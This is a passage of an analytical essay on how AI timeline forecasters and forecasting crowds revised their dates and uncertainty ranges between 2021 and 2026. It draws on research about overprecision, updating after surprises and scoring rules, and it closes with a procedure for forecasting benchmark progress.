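After he joined OpenAI in 2022, he moved his median to 2027. It stayed there through the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and was still there in January 2025, a month after OpenAI announced o3. In February he moved it to 2028, while the Metaculus crowd was moving its forecast earlier. He mainly credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between benchmark scores and useful work, though he thought slower gains from training on more data had made him receptive to it. By the end of the year his median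 was about 2030.

Several newspapers made the delay look larger than it was. They compared 2027, the year Kokotajlo and his co-authors had considered most likely in April 2025, with median dates from the new model. In a distribution with a long late tail, the most likely year comes before the median, so part of the apparent delay was a gap between the two measures that already existed in April 2025.

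AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) shows how much of the real delay came from the group's own calculations. It compares the old and new models' dates for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the automated coder. With Lifland's median settings, the date moved five years, from January 2027 to December 2031:

| Change | Approximate delay |
| --- | --- |
| Smaller speed-up from AI that helps with AI research | 2 years |
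| Updated parameter estimates | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Allowing for the computation that experiments use | 1 year |

Only 0.6 of those years came from AI improving more slowly on software tasks than the old settings predicted. The largest change partly corrected an oversight. The old model didn't account for software research getting harder as it progressed, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder.

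These errors had affected Lifland's own forecast less. In April 2025, the more conservative version of the old model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he forecast 2030 because he thought the model might be missing something. He made the same kind of adjustment in December, moving the new model's median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. The 90th percentile was then about nine times as far away as the median, up from about seven times.

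Kokotajlo widened his forecast more explicitly. He kept the new model's median but raised the probability at both ends, to 9% for AGI by the end of 2026 and 6% for no AGI by 2050. (These numbers are approximate, because the copy of his distribution in *Broad Timelines* puts the 90th percentile after 2050, which implies at least a 10% chance of no AGI by then.) He did this because the model gave later dates than his intuition did, he distrusted the main trend behind it, and he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, not because of any single surprise. Few forecasters say outright, as he did, that they are widening their uncertainty without changing their median.

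He also wrote that he had some private information and expected his next update, in one to three months, to move his dates somewhat earlier. He mentioned no offsetting chance of a large move toward later dates, and without one he should have changed his forecast immediately.

### Earlier dates in 2026

In the next update, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians also became about 1.5 years earlier. Events played a larger part in these changes than in the previous update. New models had continued a fast trend on METR's software tasks, and both forecasters shortened their estimate of how long it takes for the length of tasks models can complete to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

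Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his requirement for an automated coder. He had required 80% success on tasks that take a person three years, and now required it only on tasks that take one year. Such a judgement can affect a forecast more than the measured trend does. AI Futures Project reports that using Lifland's doubling time in Kokotajlo's version of its forecasting model delays an automated coder by four months, from June to October 2028. Also using Lifland's much higher requirement delays it by another 14 months.

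*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives only medians in its text, and a reader asked for a chart or list of numbers showing how the full distributions had changed. Greenblatt replied to the same post with a 25th percentile of mid-2028 and a median of early 2031 for automated AI research. He later said these numbers weren't accurate, because he had settled on slightly later dates after thinking more carefully, and that his views weren't very stable on reflection. Cotra had similarly said of her 2020 forecast that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days. Some of the movement in personal forecasts is noise of this kind, so a small change in width between two forecasts may not reflect a real change in uncertainty.

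In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the group moved its dates only slightly closer but felt somewhat more confident. It had added two new ways to predict when an automated coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. For Kokotajlo, both gave nearly the same date as the original method, and he narrowed his forecast a little.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three methods. In a simple version of the programming method, he estimates that AI currently doubles programmers' speed, that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 times normal speed to 19 times, which takes about 21 months. But he thinks programmers' current speed could be as little as 1.04 times normal,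 and that alone would add almost two years. He and his coauthors tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but acknowledged that their existing views might still have subconsciously biased them.

By contrast, a third author considered the model too confident and lowered its probability of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. The group also decided that its forecasts would now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. The authors hadn't previously agreed on whether to allow for a slowdown. Excluding it removes one reason for late dates, so subsequent forecasts could be narrower even if no one had learned more about AI.

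### The wider pattern

Other forecasters reversed direction at about the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks forecasts from 13 individuals, the Metaculus crowd and FutureSearch itself. Between 2023 and 2025, most moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Metaculus, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier.

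New evidence can point either way, so the reversal is not a sign of poor forecasting. How far each forecaster moved within their own distribution is more informative. In early 2026, Lifland's new median for an automated coder was at about the 37th percentile of his December forecast, assuming a bell curve on a log scale. In 2025, Greenblatt had moved his median to about the 60th percentile of his earlier forecast. Both moves are small for distributions this wide.

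The squared changes in Kokotajlo's median since the end of 2022 add up to only about 6 (in years squared), so a standard deviation of two and a half years would have been wide enough to account for them. His December 2025 forecast was far wider than that, so the reversals of 2025 and 2026 give little reason to think that these forecasts were too narrow. They do show why it would be a mistake to plan around a median that moves by a year or two every few months.

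Lifland's longer record looks worse. In 2021 he gave transformative AI about a 10% chance by 2036, and by April 2025 his median for AGI was 2031. His probability of arrival by 2031 had therefore risen at least fivefold, from at most 10% to 50%. A Bayesian should give at most a one-in-five chance of a rise that large. If the early part of his 2021 forecast followed a bell curve on a log scale, his probability for 2031 started at about 3%, and the limit is closer to one in sixteen.

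Lifland's 2021 forecast was very wide overall, but it put too little probability on early dates, which is where the surprises came. Augenblick and Rabin's movement test does not detect this problem, because his squared movements from 2021 to the end of 2025 add up to about 270, less than the 2021 forecast's variance of at least 450. That variance was high mostly because the forecast left a one-in-three chance of a date after 2100. Widening the late end further would have raised the variance without fixing the problem.

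### Who publishes

FutureSearch included only people who had published at least two precise forecasts with confidence intervals. Most famous people in AI don't do this, and those who give dates seldom revise them. The definitions match only loosely, and FutureSearch concedes that some are a stretch. The tracker also rounds the forecasts to four points in time, so it shows the direction of a change better than its size.

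Fifteen forecasts moving together are also much weaker evidence than fifteen independent opinions, because many of these people study the same METR trend, and some work together or defer to each other. Kokotajlo moved his date in early 2025 because of an argument that Lifland had helped develop, and in mid-2026 he set one of his model's inputs partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt.

People who spend years forecasting AI may also have been unusually inclined to expect it soon. In 2021 Lifland kept his dates late to allow for this, and Samotsvety's members discussed how much to worry that they hear a biased selection of arguments. In 2022 Cotra felt pressure both for and against moving her dates earlier. Most of her friends already expected AI soon and criticised her only for dates that were too late, but a large revision would have made her earlier forecast look less reasonable.

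Forecasters are also selective about publishing updates. Someone who reviews the evidence and keeps the same forecast has little reason to announce it, so a tracker of revisions will make forecasters seem to change their minds more often than they do. Changes in uncertainty also go unreported, because a forecaster who keeps the same median but widens the tails has no new date to report.

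## Why forecasters may move a forecast without widening it

In most records that include quartiles or full distributions, the forecast moved a long way and its spread stayed roughly in proportion. Where records lack that detail, some forecasters may have widened their tails without saying so. Psychologists and economists have studied the same behaviour using far more resolved forecasts than are available for AI.

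### Intervals that start out too narrow

According to Moore and Healy, psychologists usually measure overprecision by asking people for a number, such as the length of the Nile, and for a range they are 90% sure contains it. These ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. If people's errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval that contains the right answer half the time is about 41% as wide as it should be. Soll and Klayman (2004) similarly found that some intervals were only 40% as wide as they should have been, given the accuracy of people's information.

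Soll and Klayman saw much less overconfidence when people chose between two answers. The AI forecasting records fit that pattern. On early AI questions, the Metaculus crowd was well calibrated on yes-or-no events, but its interquartile range contained only two of 16 numeric outcomes.

Experts' intervals don't necessarily contain the right answer more often than novices' do. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, for intervals about both the IT industry and the university, so each group was expert on one subject and inexperienced on the other. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. In the XPT, the AI experts also had better medians than the superforecasters and left less room above those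 medians, but there the better medians mattered more.

The way a researcher asks the question also affects how wide the forecast is. Haran divided the whole range of possible values into intervals and had people give a probability for each one, which reduced overprecision and sometimes eliminated it. Metaculus collects whole distributions, while AI Impacts asks for three points, so AI Impacts should get narrower answers. It does, but the Metaculus figures also include disagreement between forecasters, which could explain the difference, and nobody has asked the same people the same AI question both ways.

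*Wide of the Mark* tested people's beliefs about chance events with known probabilities and found their distributions too wide, not too narrow. Perhaps people give ranges that are too narrow mainly when they have to judge how good their own knowledge is. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* defends narrow ranges as more informative. For example, a dinner guest who says they'll arrive "between 5 and 8" is of little use to the host. A reader replied that this explains why people use narrow ranges in daily life, but not why they still give them when someone asks for a 90% range.

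Overprecision doesn't by itself explain a missing response to surprise. Someone whose intervals are always too narrow could still widen them after every miss.

### What people learn from a miss

In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, Albert Mannes and Don Moore measured overprecision without asking participants for intervals. Participants estimated a quantity, and an error in one direction was worse for them than an error in the other. Someone who is unsure should shift her guess away from the worse error, so the size of the shift shows how sure she is. Participants shifted their guesses too little given what they knew, so confusion about the phrase "90% interval" can't fully explain overprecision. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, the most confident participants also adjusted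 their estimates least after feedback about their accuracy.

The best evidence from real forecasts comes from a quarterly survey that asks company finance chiefs to predict the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. They also give a low value that they think the return has a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, which together form an 80% interval. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) analysed 14,800 of these forecasts in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*. The average forecast and the average return were both 5%, so the finance chiefs had no overall bias to correct, but their 80% intervals contained the return only 31.5% of the time.

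Boutros and colleagues compared 4,643 forecasts with the same person's forecast a year later, after the outcome was known. People whose earlier interval had missed the outcome widened the next one by an average of 2.0 percentage points, from 12.3 to 14.3. An interval based on returns since 1950 would have been 40.6 points wide, so the widening closed only about 7% of the gap. People widened by 3 points after a first miss, but the effect had vanished by about the ninth response. Those whose early intervals were under 10 points wide needed to widen most, but they hardly widened at all.

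Forecasters may have learned less from a miss than even the 2-point widening suggests. If a forecaster's interval width varies randomly from year to year, she is more likely to miss when it happens to be narrow, and her next interval will tend to be wider even if she learned nothing. After a hit, her next interval would tend to be narrower for the same reason. Forecasters whose intervals contained the return narrowed their next ones by 5.6 points, which seems too much to come from learning alone.

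If AI forecasters responded as weakly as the finance chiefs, most records of AI forecasts couldn't show it. In the AI Impacts surveys, respondents' preference for round numbers could hide a 16% widening. On Metaculus, the range for general AI was 2.2 times as long as the wait until the median date, and a 16% widening would have raised that to about 2.6 times. That increase didn't happen, but so many people joined and left that the crowd's forecast is weak evidence of how any one person responds to a miss.

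A forecaster can also explain a miss away. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts over about two decades, and in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he describes how they defended the ones that failed. Some said the event had almost happened, or that something unforeseeable had prevented it. Others said they had been right about everything except the timing. The timing defence naturally leads an expert to move the predicted date without widening the range around it, because the expert keeps the theory that produced the original forecast.

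AI advances have mostly come sooner than forecasters predicted. Forecasters can defend a prediction that was too late by saying that the advance doesn't really count. Peter McCluskey's account of XPT superforecasters who saw recent progress as more hype fits this. But people who dismiss an advance have no reason to move their median, and most AI forecasters moved theirs by years. Reading the reasons that XPT participants wrote down would be a good way to test the idea.

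### Economists and managers after large errors

Researchers can follow the same forecasters through many surprises using economic surveys that collect full probability distributions, or at least a range. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked economists for probabilities of US growth and inflation since 1968, and the European Central Bank has run a similar survey since 1999. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) covers the US forecasts from 1982 to 2022. *Uncertainty and Change* (Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues, 2021) covers German manufacturers' sales forecasts from 2013 to 2019 and measures uncertainty as the gap between a manager's best and worst cases for the next quarter. *Pandemic-Era Uncertainty* (Meyer, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2022) uses a monthly survey of about 470 American executives, who give probabilities for their own firms'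 sales a year ahead.

| Forecasters | Surprise | Personal uncertainty afterwards | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance chiefs, share returns | Return outside the 80% interval | Up 16% in the forecast a year later | Boutros and colleagues |
| German manufacturers, sales | Growth 10 points below the firm's average | Up about 2 points the next quarter, from an average of 12.4 | Bachmann and colleagues |
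| German manufacturers, sales | Growth 10 points above the firm's average | Up about 1 point the next quarter | Bachmann and colleagues |
| American firms, sales | Start of the pandemic | Doubled, then fell about halfway back by mid-2021 | Meyer and colleagues |
| US economists, next year's growth | Start of the pandemic | Doubled | Liberty Street Economics |
| US economists, next year's inflation | The pandemic and the inflation that followed | No dramatic rise from 2020 to 2022 | Liberty Street Economics |

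People widen their forecasts after surprises, but usually by much less than a doubling. The two doublings came from a pandemic that also made the future harder to predict, so they don't show how people respond to a wrong forecast alone.

The inflation forecasts are the closest parallel to AI. Most economists raised their central forecasts sharply between 2020 and 2022 but on average became only slightly less certain. They had reason to be more cautious, because over the whole record their average squared error at horizons of one to two years was two to four times the variance they had stated, although the estimates for inflation are imprecise and also compatible with good calibration. At horizons under a year they were, if anything, too cautious. Many AI forecasts look more than two years ahead, and this pattern suggests that people underestimate their possible error most at such long horizons.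 *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys* (Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro, 2022) found that close to two years ahead, economists' stated uncertainty about output growth was unrelated to their accuracy.

Forecasters also differ in how they react to surprises. *Are professional forecasters Bayesian?* (Manzan, 2021) examined forecasts for the current year, which should become more certain each quarter as data come in. Large surprises often made forecasters less certain instead. For US inflation, though, one small group reacted strongly to surprises in either direction, while the largest group barely reacted.

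Manzan treats any fall in certainty as a departure from Bayes' rule, but it is one only if forecasters know how noisy the data are. In *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024) also showed that one of his tests doesn't work for variances. Using a better test, they found that uncertainty does normally fall as the year goes on. Their criticism doesn't affect his results on surprises.

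LEAP could provide the same kind of evidence for AI once it has asked enough of the same questions before and after a surprise, with the same forecast horizon each time. Economists can draw on decades of quarterly surveys for this evidence.

### Averages that hide individual changes

A published forecast can stay the same width or narrow while the forecasters who contributed to it become less certain. In October 2003 the US government announced that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 7.2% in the third quarter, and forecasters raised their predictions for the year. The standard deviation of their averaged distribution fell from 0.80 to 0.68 points, but Manzan found that 13 of the 20 forecasters reported more uncertainty than in the previous quarter.

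Some of those 13 may not have felt less sure. The survey form divides growth into bands one point wide, and four forecasters had put 100% on growth between 2% and 3%. Someone who moved from that band to a range of 2.5% to 3.5% would have to split the probability between two bands, and would look less certain even though the range was as wide as before. The European form caused a bigger distortion in early 2009, when its lowest band was everything below −1% and forecasters put about 70% of their probability there on average. The next quarter the bands went down to −6%, and stated uncertainty jumped, partly because forecasters could now show how far below −1% they thought growth might fall. Hypermind's cap on standard deviations limited AI forecasters in a similar way.

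Disagreement among forecasters can be just as misleading a measure of their uncertainty. When the pandemic began, the interquartile range of economists' central forecasts for US growth in cash terms rose from 0.6 to 4.6 percentage points in one quarter, while firms' own uncertainty about sales only doubled. By mid-2021 the economists mostly agreed again, but Meyer and colleagues found that firms were still about 1.5 times as uncertain as before the pandemic. Banque de France also reports low disagreement alongside high uncertainty in late 2025, when nearly all forecasters expected euro-area inflation close to 2% but their individual uncertainty was in the top tenth of readings since 1999.

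Some forecasters may also widen their forecasts without the combined forecast showing it. Suppose nine people all put their 90th percentile for some AI milestone at 2040, and after a surprise four of them move it to 2070. The average rises to 2053, but the median is still 2040. Dropping the most extreme answers before averaging has a similar effect. The XPT's published intervals are medians of individual percentiles, so they would not show a change that only a minority made. Anyone with the individual answers could check whether this happened.

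Old forecasts also dilute any widening by people who update. If a fifth of a crowd doubles its standard deviation and the rest leave their old forecasts in place, the crowd's standard deviation rises by only 26%, assuming the medians don't move. If the medians do move, the old forecasts add width instead, until they drop out of the crowd forecast. Metaculus would need to publish the distribution for recently updated forecasts alone to separate the two effects.

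Discussion narrows a pooled forecast if it brings people's medians together, even when nobody becomes more certain. This may have happened among the XPT superforecasters, whose median dates for advanced AI ended up much closer together, but it can't explain results from surveys whose respondents never talk to each other. Another possible explanation is that forecasters did widen their forecasts, but headlines gave only the medians. Kokotajlo's published distribution shows that this is possible, though the Metaculus quartiles show that it isn't the general explanation.

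### Points and prizes

Some people suspect that forecasting sites reward false precision, since a narrow forecast that turns out right earns more points. A proper scoring rule prevents this. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she really believes. A common example is the log score, the logarithm of the probability density she gave to the actual outcome. If her real belief is a bell curve with standard deviation σ and she states s instead, her expected score, apart from a constant, is

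−ln s − σ²/(2s²)

which is highest when s = σ. Stating half her real standard deviation costs her 0.81 on average, and stating double costs her 0.32, so this rule punishes false precision more than excessive caution. Under the continuous ranked probability score, the balance is reversed: halving the standard deviation worsens the expected score by 8%, and doubling it worsens the score by 16%. Both rules are proper, but a forecaster who isn't sure of her own uncertainty has a reason to lean wide under the first and narrow under the second.

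A prize for finishing first can reward a forecaster for stating a narrower range than she believes. Suppose she and 99 rivals all believe that a benchmark score will follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the rivals all submit that forecast. If she submits it too, they tie. If she states a standard deviation of 5 points instead, she gets the highest log score whenever the result is within 6.8 points of the median, which happens about half the time. This lowers her expected score but greatly improves her chance of winning. After a surprise, she would have the same incentive to move her median and keep her range narrow.

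Competition for prize money may explain why forecasts in Hypermind's cash contest were narrower than those on Metaculus in the summer of 2022, but the two sites also had different forecasters, and Hypermind capped how wide a range could be. Eli Lifland wanted to give wider ranges than the contest allowed, so competition for money wasn't what kept his narrow. A contest could test the effect properly by randomly assigning half its forecasters to be paid by score and the other half by rank. Prizes can't have mattered much in the AI Impacts surveys, where respondents earned nothing for accuracy, and they probably matter little for forecasts of dates decades away.

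A simpler explanation is that few forecasters care about the width. Manzan cites a survey of the US forecasters in which only 8 said they used their own probability distributions in their work, while 17 said they produced them just for the forecasting survey. Forecasters who give the width little thought would probably keep answering in their usual way after a surprise. The AI researchers' round-number answers may reflect this kind of habit, but nobody has asked them how they chose those numbers.

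### Forecasters who had no need to widen

Some forecasters may have kept the same width because it was already right. AI Digest's respondents had little to correct because their intervals for the 2025 benchmarks were about the right width, unlike those of the finance chiefs or the 2021 Hypermind forecasters. If this explanation is right, later outcomes should keep landing inside unchanged ranges, which benchmark forecasts can test every year. The Metaculus ranges for general AI have so far contained the crowd's later medians, but this is much weaker evidence because the crowd could be wrong both times.

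Others may have learned something that justified keeping the same width. A surprising advance can make a forecaster less sure how soon the next one will come but more confident that progress won't stall for fifty years. Her forecast then has a fatter early tail and a thinner late tail, and its total width may not change. The finance chiefs also adjusted unevenly. When the return came in above their interval, they widened the part above their central forecast by 38% and the part below it by 13%. Boutros and colleagues adjusted these estimates for differences between people and between survey dates. On Metaculus, the late tail for general AI shrank between 2022 and 2024, but because quartiles are missing, it is hard to tell whether the early side widened to match.

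Widening a forecast after good news can be unnecessary. Bachmann and colleagues found that managers at the German manufacturers became less certain after unusually strong growth, even though their next forecasts were no less accurate than usual. The managers also became less certain after unusually weak growth, but their next errors were somewhat larger, so the added uncertainty was at least partly justified. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that managers trust information less when it is unfamiliar, whether or not the business has become harder to predict.

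## What better updating would have looked like

In July 2022, forecasters who had just mispredicted the MATH result had to predict what the record would be a year later. It turned out to be OpenAI's 69.6%, so we can use that result to compare the ways they could have revised their forecasts.

### The MATH forecast in log-odds

When Hypermind's forecasters made their predictions in 2021, the MATH record was 6.9%, or −2.60 in log-odds. They expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, a gain of 0.67 in log-odds. Minerva scored 50.3%, or 0.01 in log-odds, so the actual gain was 2.61, almost four times the gain they expected.

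A forecaster who took the jump of 2.61 as the new pace of progress would have added the same again to the new record and predicted 93% for June 2023. If she had instead treated the jump as a one-off and added the old expected gain of 0.67, she would have predicted 66.5%. The actual gain was 0.82, so the first forecast would have been 23 percentage points too high and the second only three points too low.

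This comparison is rough because the periods differ in length. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* dates the 6.9% to 5 March 2021, almost 16 months before Minerva. Over that time, the surprising gain averages 1.98 a year, which predicts 88%. The expected gain of 0.67 predicts 63% if forecasters meant it to cover the same 16 months, and 71% if they meant only the nine months left when the contest closed. Either way, the old pace gives the more accurate prediction.

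A forecaster in 2022 had some reason to expect a slowdown. About 0.7 of the 2.61 gain in log-odds came from taking Minerva's most common answer to each problem, a technique researchers can introduce only once. Steinhardt's guess that progress would continue at 60% of its former rate works out to about 45% in log-odds, and the actual figure was 41%.

Still, this is hindsight about one benchmark, and MMLU gives the opposite answer. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, forecasters expected 57.1%, and the 2022 record was 67.5%. Repeating the expected gain of 0.53 from there gives 78% for 2023, and repeating the actual gain of 0.98 gives 85%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, so this time the forecaster who believed in the new speed would have been nearly right. (A fine-tuned version of GPT-3 had reached 53.9%. Starting from that score lowers the two predictions to 70% and 79%, and the faster pace is still closer.)

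### Scoring the possible revisions

The table compares complete forecasts by log score, assuming each is a bell curve in log-odds. The old standard deviation is 0.27, the largest that Hypermind's 2021 MMLU forecast could have had, and widening doubles it to 0.54. Every forecast starts from the 2022 record, so "shift" means replacing the old expected gain with the gain that surprised forecasters. Higher scores are better, and a lead of 0.69 means the result had twice the probability density under the higher-scoring forecast.

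| Revision | 90% interval for MATH | Score on MATH | Score on MMLU | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 56–76% | 0.25 | −1.97 | −1.7 |
| Widening only | 45–83% | −0.34 | −0.89 | −1.2 |
| Shift only | 90–96% | −21.8 | 0.25 | −21.5 |
| Shift and widening | 85–97% | −5.8 | −0.34 | −6.2 |

(Some scores match because the better pace happened to miss by 0.14 on both benchmarks.)

The revision that only widens the range has the best total because it never does very badly, and it is the only one whose 90% interval contains both results. But on MATH, a forecaster who changed only the starting score would have beaten it, because her median was close and her range was narrow. On MMLU, both revisions that adopted the faster pace beat it.

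The order of the top two depends on the width. Hypermind's four misses in 2022, measured in log-odds, have a root mean square of 1.0. A forecaster who kept the old pace and used that as her standard deviation would have scored −2.0 in total, slightly worse than if she hadn't widened. But the same width would have raised the total for the faster pace from −6.2 to −3.5. She would have accepted a moderate loss on both benchmarks in exchange for protection against a bad guess about the pace.

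### The cost of the wrong width

Under the log score, a forecaster who gets the centre of a bell curve right but states k times its standard deviation loses an average of

ln k + 1/(2k²) − 1/2

The first term grows as she widens her forecast, while the second shrinks because results far from the centre are penalised less.

| Stated width ÷ true width | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
| 1/3 | 2.90 |
| 1/2 | 0.81 |
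| 3/4 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.65 |

Someone whose range is half as wide as it should be loses as much as someone whose range is about 3.5 times as wide as it should be. Small errors in either direction matter little. The intervals in the psychology experiments were about 41% of the right width, which would give a loss of about 1.6.

After a surprise, a forecaster usually doesn't know how wide her forecast should be. The formula implies that if she states a single bell curve, its variance should be the average of the variances she considers possible. If she thought in July 2022 that the right standard deviation was equally likely to be 0.27 or 1.0, she should have stated 0.73, which is above their midpoint. The better forecasters came close to this. Steinhardt's MMLU forecast implied a standard deviation of about 0.65, and the upper half of the Metaculus crowd's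 MATH forecast implied about 0.80.

Extra width can also make up for some bias in the median. If her median is off by one true standard deviation and she doesn't move it, she does best to widen her forecast by 41%, which still leaves an average loss of 0.35. Correcting the median would remove the loss.

### How far new benchmarks move in their first year or so

The 2021 forecasters could have done better before any surprise by looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. Owain Evans gave the example of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and the table adds some later cases. One is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to resist memorisation. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported the starting score of 3%, for o3. The later score, for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*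 (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between them | Gain in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAMBADA | 7.3% | 49% | Up to a year | 2.5 |
| MMLU | 43.9% | 60.0% | 17 months | 0.7 |
| MATH | 6.9% | 50.3% | 16 months | 2.6 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40.7% | 13 months | 3.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | About 85% | 9 months | 5.2 |

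The four benchmarks that started below 10% all gained at least 2.5 in log-odds, which would take a score of 6.9% to about 47%. People often remember these benchmarks because scores on them rose quickly, so a complete list would include more slow starters. The timing also varies. The MATH record stayed at about 7% for the benchmark's first year, so a forecaster who expected a LAMBADA-sized gain by March 2022 would have been badly wrong.

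A separate probability for a jump handles this better than one wide bell curve. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 had put 85% on Hypermind's median with a standard deviation of 0.27, and 15% on a LAMBADA-sized gain with a standard deviation of 1.0. She would have scored −2.8 on Minerva's result, against −25.4 for the narrow forecast alone. If no jump had come, reserving the 15% would have lowered her score by only about 0.16. On those numbers, allowing for a jump would have improved her expected score even if the real chance of one was only 1%.

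A forecaster also needs to estimate the chance that a year passes without progress. Steinhardt's group counted six leading language model papers since the beginning of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is 18%. For large-scale work on mathematics, the group guessed 1.1 papers a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance of a year with neither. The group's final figure was higher, at 12%, because the two kinds of work tend to slow down together and a new model's developers might not test it on MATH.

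What to expect after a jump is less clear. Steinhardt found that on older benchmarks, huge early gains were usually followed by slower ones. On one benchmark, the record rose from 67% to 86% within two months, then took four more months to pass 90%. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* finds a related pattern in 25 categories of video game speedrunning, where improvements shrink as records accumulate, and adapts the resulting model to machine learning benchmarks.

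Progress on FrontierMath, unlike on MATH, did not slow after a jump. The record score rose by 3.5 in log-odds over the 13 months to the end of 2025 and by another 3.1 in the next nine months, reaching 94% in September 2026. A forecaster who had assumed a slowdown based on MATH would have guessed far too low. After a jump, it therefore makes sense to give substantial probability to both the old pace and the new one, weighted according to what caused the jump.

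### A procedure for the next surprise

A forecaster could put these lessons into practice in five steps:

1. Record at least the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, along with the date, the current record and the rules for what counts.
2. Make a new forecast at regular intervals for the same distance ahead, such as one year, and keep the old ones.
3. Set the width from past errors on similar benchmarks, measured in log-odds.
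4. Give separate probabilities to no progress, ordinary progress and a jump.
5. Write down in advance which results would change the model, and how.

The second step keeps late forecasts from making forecasters look better than they were. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* shows quartiles of 85.6% and 87.9%, close to the result of 86.4%. But the crowd had almost certainly seen GPT-4's score, which OpenAI had published more than three months before the deadline. Steinhardt's quartiles from the previous July were 12 points apart.

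For the third step, forecasters could use conformal prediction, which sorts the sizes of past errors and sets the margin to one that is larger than the desired share of them. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses this method because the uncertainty in a fitted trend line gives ranges that are too narrow. That uncertainty covers only where the line is, while new results also scatter around the line. Conformal prediction works only if the next error comes from the same kind of situation as the earlier ones, so a year-ahead forecast needs errors from earlier year-ahead forecasts.

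Applied to July 2022, the method gives a very wide range. The largest of only four past errors can support at most an 80% interval, and a 90% interval needs at least nine errors. The largest error was the MATH miss, at 1.94. Adding it to the old-pace forecast gives an upper end of 93%, the same figure as repeating the jump, because the miss was the difference between the two paces. The lower end is the existing record of 50.3%, so the interval runs from no progress to a repeat of Minerva's jump. That may be too wide to be much use, but it fairly reflects how little can be learned from four errors.

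Backtesting can give a forecaster more errors to measure. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) tries its methods on six older benchmarks, then uses the best method to forecast scores on three tests of AI agents. One of its methods fits an S-curve to the best scores so far. A forecaster can fit the same kind of curve to the scores available at each of many past dates, then check how far each prediction was from the actual score a year later. Her method may look more accurate than it is if she chose it knowing how those years turned out.

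Records from forecasting sites also help, if the forecasts were made equally far ahead. Open Philanthropy has analysed the Metaculus forecasts for 69 resolved AI questions, including how accuracy varied with the forecast horizon. But most of that analysis uses forecasts from the moment a question closed, and their errors are likely to be too small for setting year-ahead ranges.

The fifth step makes it harder to explain away a miss. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026), which grades the predictions in a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, states in advance what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts. A benchmark forecaster might write that if a record gains more than 2 in log-odds within a year, she will give the old pace and the new one equal odds. She would then keep her model unchanged after small misses. This matches Epoch AI's advice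 on the 2025 benchmark forecasts that forecasters as a group shouldn't update much because of the overshooting.

### Whether a very wide forecast is any use

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that almost everyone should have a wide distribution for the arrival of transformative AI. Well-informed people disagree by decades, so anyone who gives a narrow range is assuming that most of them are wrong. Many of the experts also have wide distributions. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

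Knüppel and Krüger showed that widening a forecast to include disagreement among forecasters can make it too wide if each forecaster has already stated their own uncertainty correctly. That is less of a worry for AI timelines, because the wording effects in the AI Impacts surveys suggest that researchers' personal ranges are too narrow.

The practical objection is that a forecast of 3 to 100 years is no help in deciding what to do. Ord himself thinks a policymaker who understood Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution would conclude that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen", and says this is a pretty good summary. One reader of the essay said that most people find even "between 2030 and 2040" too vague to help.

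Ord uses his own choice about whether to write another book as an example. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner. The book would therefore keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, which may be enough to make it worth writing.

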